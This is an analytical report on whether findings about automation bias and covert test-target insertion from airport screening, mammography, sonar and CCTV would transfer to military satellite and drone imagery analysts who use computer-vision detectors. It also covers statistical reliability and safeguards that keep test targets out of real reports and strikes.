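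At an airport, the step after an alarm usually corrects any mistake the machine has made. A mistake may be irreversible if the next step is a strike, as may have happened after Maven detected the farm labourers' vehicle in Syria in 2019. Commanders therefore require people to review targets first. In the process Probasco describes, computer vision helps soldiers identify and choose targets, and the chain of command must then approve a request to strike.

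Several reviewers may approve a target without checking it independently. Suppose each of two reviewers would wrongly accept 10% of false targets. If their errors are independent, 1% will pass both. If the second reviewer sees the same detection box on the same image and always agrees with the first, 10% will pass. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams too, so it is safer to assume the real figure is somewhere between the two. A reviewer who first judged the image without the box, or who had information from another source, would be a better check.

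The airport method makes more sense where an alarm leads only to another look. An agency could let every alarm above a threshold trigger a new satellite image without asking an analyst first. A false alarm would then waste one image, but satellites can take only a limited number, and a vehicle may have moved before the next image arrives.

### How likely each finding is to transfer

The grades below are my judgements of whether each effect would appear among working analysts, not of how large it would be. I treat time saved and targets found separately because the evidence for time saved is much stronger.

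| Civilian finding | Condition it depends on | Transfer to imagery analysts |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore correct alarms when most alarms are false | A second look does not settle whether the alarm is correct | Likely for vehicles and other small targets, unlikely for large, distinctive sites |
| People miss targets the machine has not marked | They have little time or reason to search unmarked areas | Likely, and probably worse than in mammography |
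| Miscues hide other kinds of target | One person must find several kinds of target, and the machine marks only some | Uncertain |
| The machine helps most with hard targets | It detects something that people cannot see | Uncertain, and unlikely where camouflage or decoys fool both |
| The machine helps weaker observers most | It is better at the task than they are | Likely |
| Sorting saves time | Nearly all targets get a high rank | Likely |
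| Sorting leads people to find more targets | People were missing targets that they could have recognised | Uncertain |
| Letting an alarm decide the next step improves detection | The next step is cheap and shows whether the alarm was right | Uncertain for a new image, unlikely for a strike |

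## Could test targets be inserted into an imagery analyst's work?

An agency could probably use inserted targets to measure analysts who search still images, such as satellite tiles, when nobody is waiting to act on the result. The numbers are similar to those at airports. Safety is the harder problem, because a fake missile launcher could end up in an analyst's report and reach a commander.

### Test cases in breast screening

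When Evans and colleagues inserted 100 known mammograms into a hospital's routine screening, they had to make each one look like a new patient's. They invented names, identity numbers and dates of birth, but kept the true year. Forty-six came with earlier mammograms for comparison. They also blocked the cases from official reporting. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none of the 14 said they had recognised one.

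Evans's group suggested using the method for routine audits. Judging individual radiologists would require many more cases, since each saw only seven or eight. The method also gave radiologists no feedback when they missed a test cancer.

Britain tests its breast screening readers away from their daily work. All of them must take part in PERFORMS, which twice a year gives them sets of 60 cases with more difficult cancers than usual. Such sets are used partly because an audit of routine readings can take several years to gather enough cancers to classify a reader, according to *Look how far we have come*, a review of reader training.

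*Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) states that PERFORMS accurately reflects performance in real screening. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) gives that claim weaker support. It sorted 447 readers into four groups by their detection and recall rates over three years of real screening. Readers who found many cancers at work had higher PERFORMS scores than those who found few and recalled many healthy women, but the reported test statistic implies that the grouping explained less than 4% of the variation in scores. The true link is probably stronger, because sorting readers into four groups discards information and a single reader's real detection rate depends partly on luck. Even so, a PERFORMS score looks like only a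 rough guide to how one person performs at work.

### Sonar, surveillance cameras and cockpits

No armed force appears to have published an account of inserting test targets into imagery analysts' live work. The closest military precedent comes from sonar, where operators listen and watch for weak, infrequent signals and usually don't find out whether they were right.

Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, ran four experiments in which they added artificial signals to the display and gave participants feedback on their performance. Participants detected the real targets much sooner, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. They spent more time looking at the display, demanded less evidence before reporting a target and became better at telling targets from noise. The higher rate of signals did not fully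 explain the gain. False alarms rose modestly, but participants soon recognised most of them as false. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators and prototype displays. These results are better than those Becker's group obtained with letters, and the participants were more relevant, but they come from experiments rather than watches at sea.

Surveillance video is a closer match for drone video, but the results are less encouraging. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), in *Threat image projection in CCTV*, proposed superimposing test threats on live camera feeds during normal shifts. Their laboratory, part of the British Home Office, had previously tested operators with filmed video, but people who know they are being tested are likely to concentrate harder. *CCTV: A challenging case for threat image projection implementation* reports an experiment in which 73 people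 watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant. Some saw inserted objects that resembled the events they were looking for, some saw generic objects, and some saw none. There were signs that the objects made people more alert, but no statistically significant benefit. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Armed forces put artificial objects on live displays for training. Cubic's *SITL-LVC* says that the company has injected synthetic aircraft into fighter cockpit displays during more than 97 sorties. The pilots were on training flights, however, so they had no reason to assume that every aircraft on the display was real.

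### How many test targets would it take?

Suppose an analyst inspects 12,000 images in half a year, or about 100 each working day, and 1% of them carry a test target, which gives 120 test events. From the airport data of Buser and colleagues, we can estimate how reliably the scores would separate strong analysts from weak ones. The number of events that screeners needed for a reliability of 0.7 varied between half-years, so the table gives the best, average and worst cases.

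| Airport half-year | Events needed for 0.7 | Reliability with 120 events | Reliability with 240 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 93 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Average | 125 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Worst | 189 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With 120 events, an agency could compare groups of analysts, but it should not discipline or retrain anyone based on their score. Those decisions require a reliability of at least 0.8, which would normally mean putting test targets in 2% of images or waiting a year.

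All these figures assume that analysts differ from one another as much as screeners do. If the true variance between analysts were half as large, 120 events would give a reliability of 0.60 even in the best case. If it were twice as large, the reliability would be 0.86. Nobody has published data showing which is more likely, so an agency would have to estimate reliability from its own first half-year of data.

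The precision of one person's score depends much less on this assumption. An analyst who finds 96 of 120 test targets has a measured hit rate of 80%, and the true rate probably lies between 72% and 86%. Scores for particular kinds of target would be much less precise. If the 120 test targets were split equally among four kinds, each analyst would see 30 of each, and the reliability of each score would be about 0.43 in the best case.

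Live video does not divide into separate images, so an agency would have to count hours instead of images. At one test target an hour, 120 targets would take 120 hours of watching. An inserted vehicle would also have to move convincingly from frame to frame.

### Measuring the analyst and the detector together

The X-ray machines in the study by Buser's group had no automated explosives detection, so its very large data set describes only people working without that aid. An agency that wanted to measure how well an analyst and a detector work together would have to decide whether to insert targets before or after the detector processes the image.

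If the agency inserts test targets before the detector runs, the detector marks some and misses others, much as it would with real targets. The test then covers the whole process, including any software that ranks images and leaves the lowest-ranked ones unopened. Random checks of unmarked tiles would find very few missed targets, but the agency would know where to look for inserted ones. However, a neural network may respond to the edges of the inserted patch, which would make the test overstate how well the detector works.

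If the agency inserts targets after the detector has run, it can choose which ones get a mark, but the unmarked targets may not be the kind that the detector really misses. A sensible compromise is to run the detector on real archived images first and use the targets it failed to mark.

Either way, the agency could directly measure how often analysts miss unmarked targets. If the detector marks 80% of test targets, each analyst will get 24 unmarked ones in half a year. That is too few to judge one person, because someone who found 12 of them could have a true hit rate from about 31% to 69%. But 50 analysts would get 1,200 between them, enough to measure the group's hit rate to within about three percentage points.

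A low hit rate on unmarked targets could mean that analysts rely too much on the detector or that those targets are hard to see. To find out which, the agency could turn off the detector's marks in a random half of working sessions and compare the hit rates on the same targets. With 600 unmarked test targets in each condition, the agency would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a drop from 37% to 30%, like the one in Taplin's mammography study.

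The agency would also need images it knows to be empty, to measure false alarms as well as hits. Evans's group included 50 normal mammograms for this reason, each with at least two years of follow-up without cancer. Archived images of places that later turned out to be harmless could serve the same purpose.

### Live work or a separate test set?

A separate set like PERFORMS is safer and easier to control. Everyone reads the same images, so nobody scores better by getting easier ones, and the organisers can design a set to address a particular fault. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls, and 409 readers took it. The same images can also be used to score a machine. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on 600 PERFORMS cases that human readers had interpreted between 2012 and 2023.

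But test sets can overstate how well people perform at work. Evans's radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine screening, yet all six who later took the laboratory test found the same seven of them. On the test results alone, those seven would have seemed easy to find.

Some military training falls between the two methods. Matt Martin of the simulation company CAE told Breaking Defense about software that streams synthetic data to intelligence analysts' own terminals, so that they can practise with their everyday tools. He compared it to switching the intelligence cell into "training mode". However, the analysts still know that the targets are not real, and they presumably expect to find some.

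An agency could use a separate test set to compare analysts and detectors, and insert a smaller number of targets into ordinary work to find out how much performance drops there. The inserted targets would best go in a backlog of images that nobody needs urgently. Evans's group similarly used mammograms that radiologists read in batches, hours or days after the examination.

### Keeping test targets out of reports and strikes

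On 9 November 1979, simulated data entered the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of missile attack, and produced false signs of a mass raid. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the incident. The system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to *False Alarm*, a declassified memorandum to the president. Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way.

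NORAD responded by building a separate site for developing and testing software. An agency that wants to test analysts during live work cannot copy this remedy, because the false target has to reach the screens they normally use. Separation can also fail. In March 1980, staff ran a simulation at a radar station that was not yet in service. One simulated target was mistaken for a real one, and about a minute after the simulation started, NORAD called a conference to assess it. According to *False Events*, a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum, the staff had followed the simulation procedures exactly.

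The safest design would add the target only to the copy of the image on one analyst's screen. When the analyst marked the target, the software would reveal the test before a report form could open. A separate check would block any report that matched the time and place of a test. If that check stopped working, the insertions would stop too. The agency would also have to keep test images out of the archive and the detectors' training data.

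Software cannot stop an analyst from telling a colleague about a test target before marking it. Before the mistaken strike in Afghanistan, people relayed each sighting from the drone's video as it came in. Agencies should therefore not insert test targets into live video that supports troops or strikes, even though this is where they would most like to know how well analysts perform.

Analysts might also mistake a real target for a test. If one tile in 4,100 contains a missile site, as in the search of south-eastern China, 12,000 tiles would contain about three real sites and 120 test targets. Analysts would soon learn that almost any target they find is artificial. This matters less if they can find out whether a target is real only by reporting it, but they might still report it less urgently.

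### Keeping the test realistic

At airports, artefacts were most common when the software placed threats among loose items in a tray. The equivalent in overhead imagery is a vehicle inserted on open ground, where an analyst may notice that the vehicle has left no tracks or that its shadow falls the wrong way. Airports can avoid simple backgrounds, but an agency may need to test whether analysts find launchers in the desert. It could also insert harmless objects, such as farm lorries, in the same way, so that signs of editing would not reveal a target. Analysts who know a site well will also compare it with earlier images, so a test target that should have been there for months has to appear in those too.

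Analysts would take longer to learn the library. An airport library holds about 250 objects. If an analyst and a screener each used one library of that size, an analyst who saw 240 test targets a year would see each object about once a year on average, while the average screener would see each nearly three times. Analysts would learn a library of 50 launchers and radars much sooner. Buser's advice to replace the easiest images as hit rates approach 90% would apply here too.

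Replacing the test images does not help if the new ones show old methods of concealment. In the letter-search experiments by Becker's group, test targets improved detection only of similar targets, so a library of last year's camouflage could draw attention away from this year's. The agency could hide real vehicles on its own training ranges, using the opponent's latest known methods, and photograph them by satellite. This would be the military counterpart of a covert test. It would be too expensive to provide hundreds of events per analyst, but it would show whether scores on the inserted targets still reflected how well analysts find vehicles hidden by current methods. New versions of the detector would also miss different targets, so after every update the agency would have to check which test targets the detector failed to mark.

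Finally, an analyst who has found the test target may stop looking. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a reader who finds something in one breast and overlooks a cancer in the other. The analyst could then inspect the original image without the test target, as screeners do with bags. This would add only about 1% to the number of images inspected. The analyst should also do this after missing the test target, because they may have missed a real one beside it.
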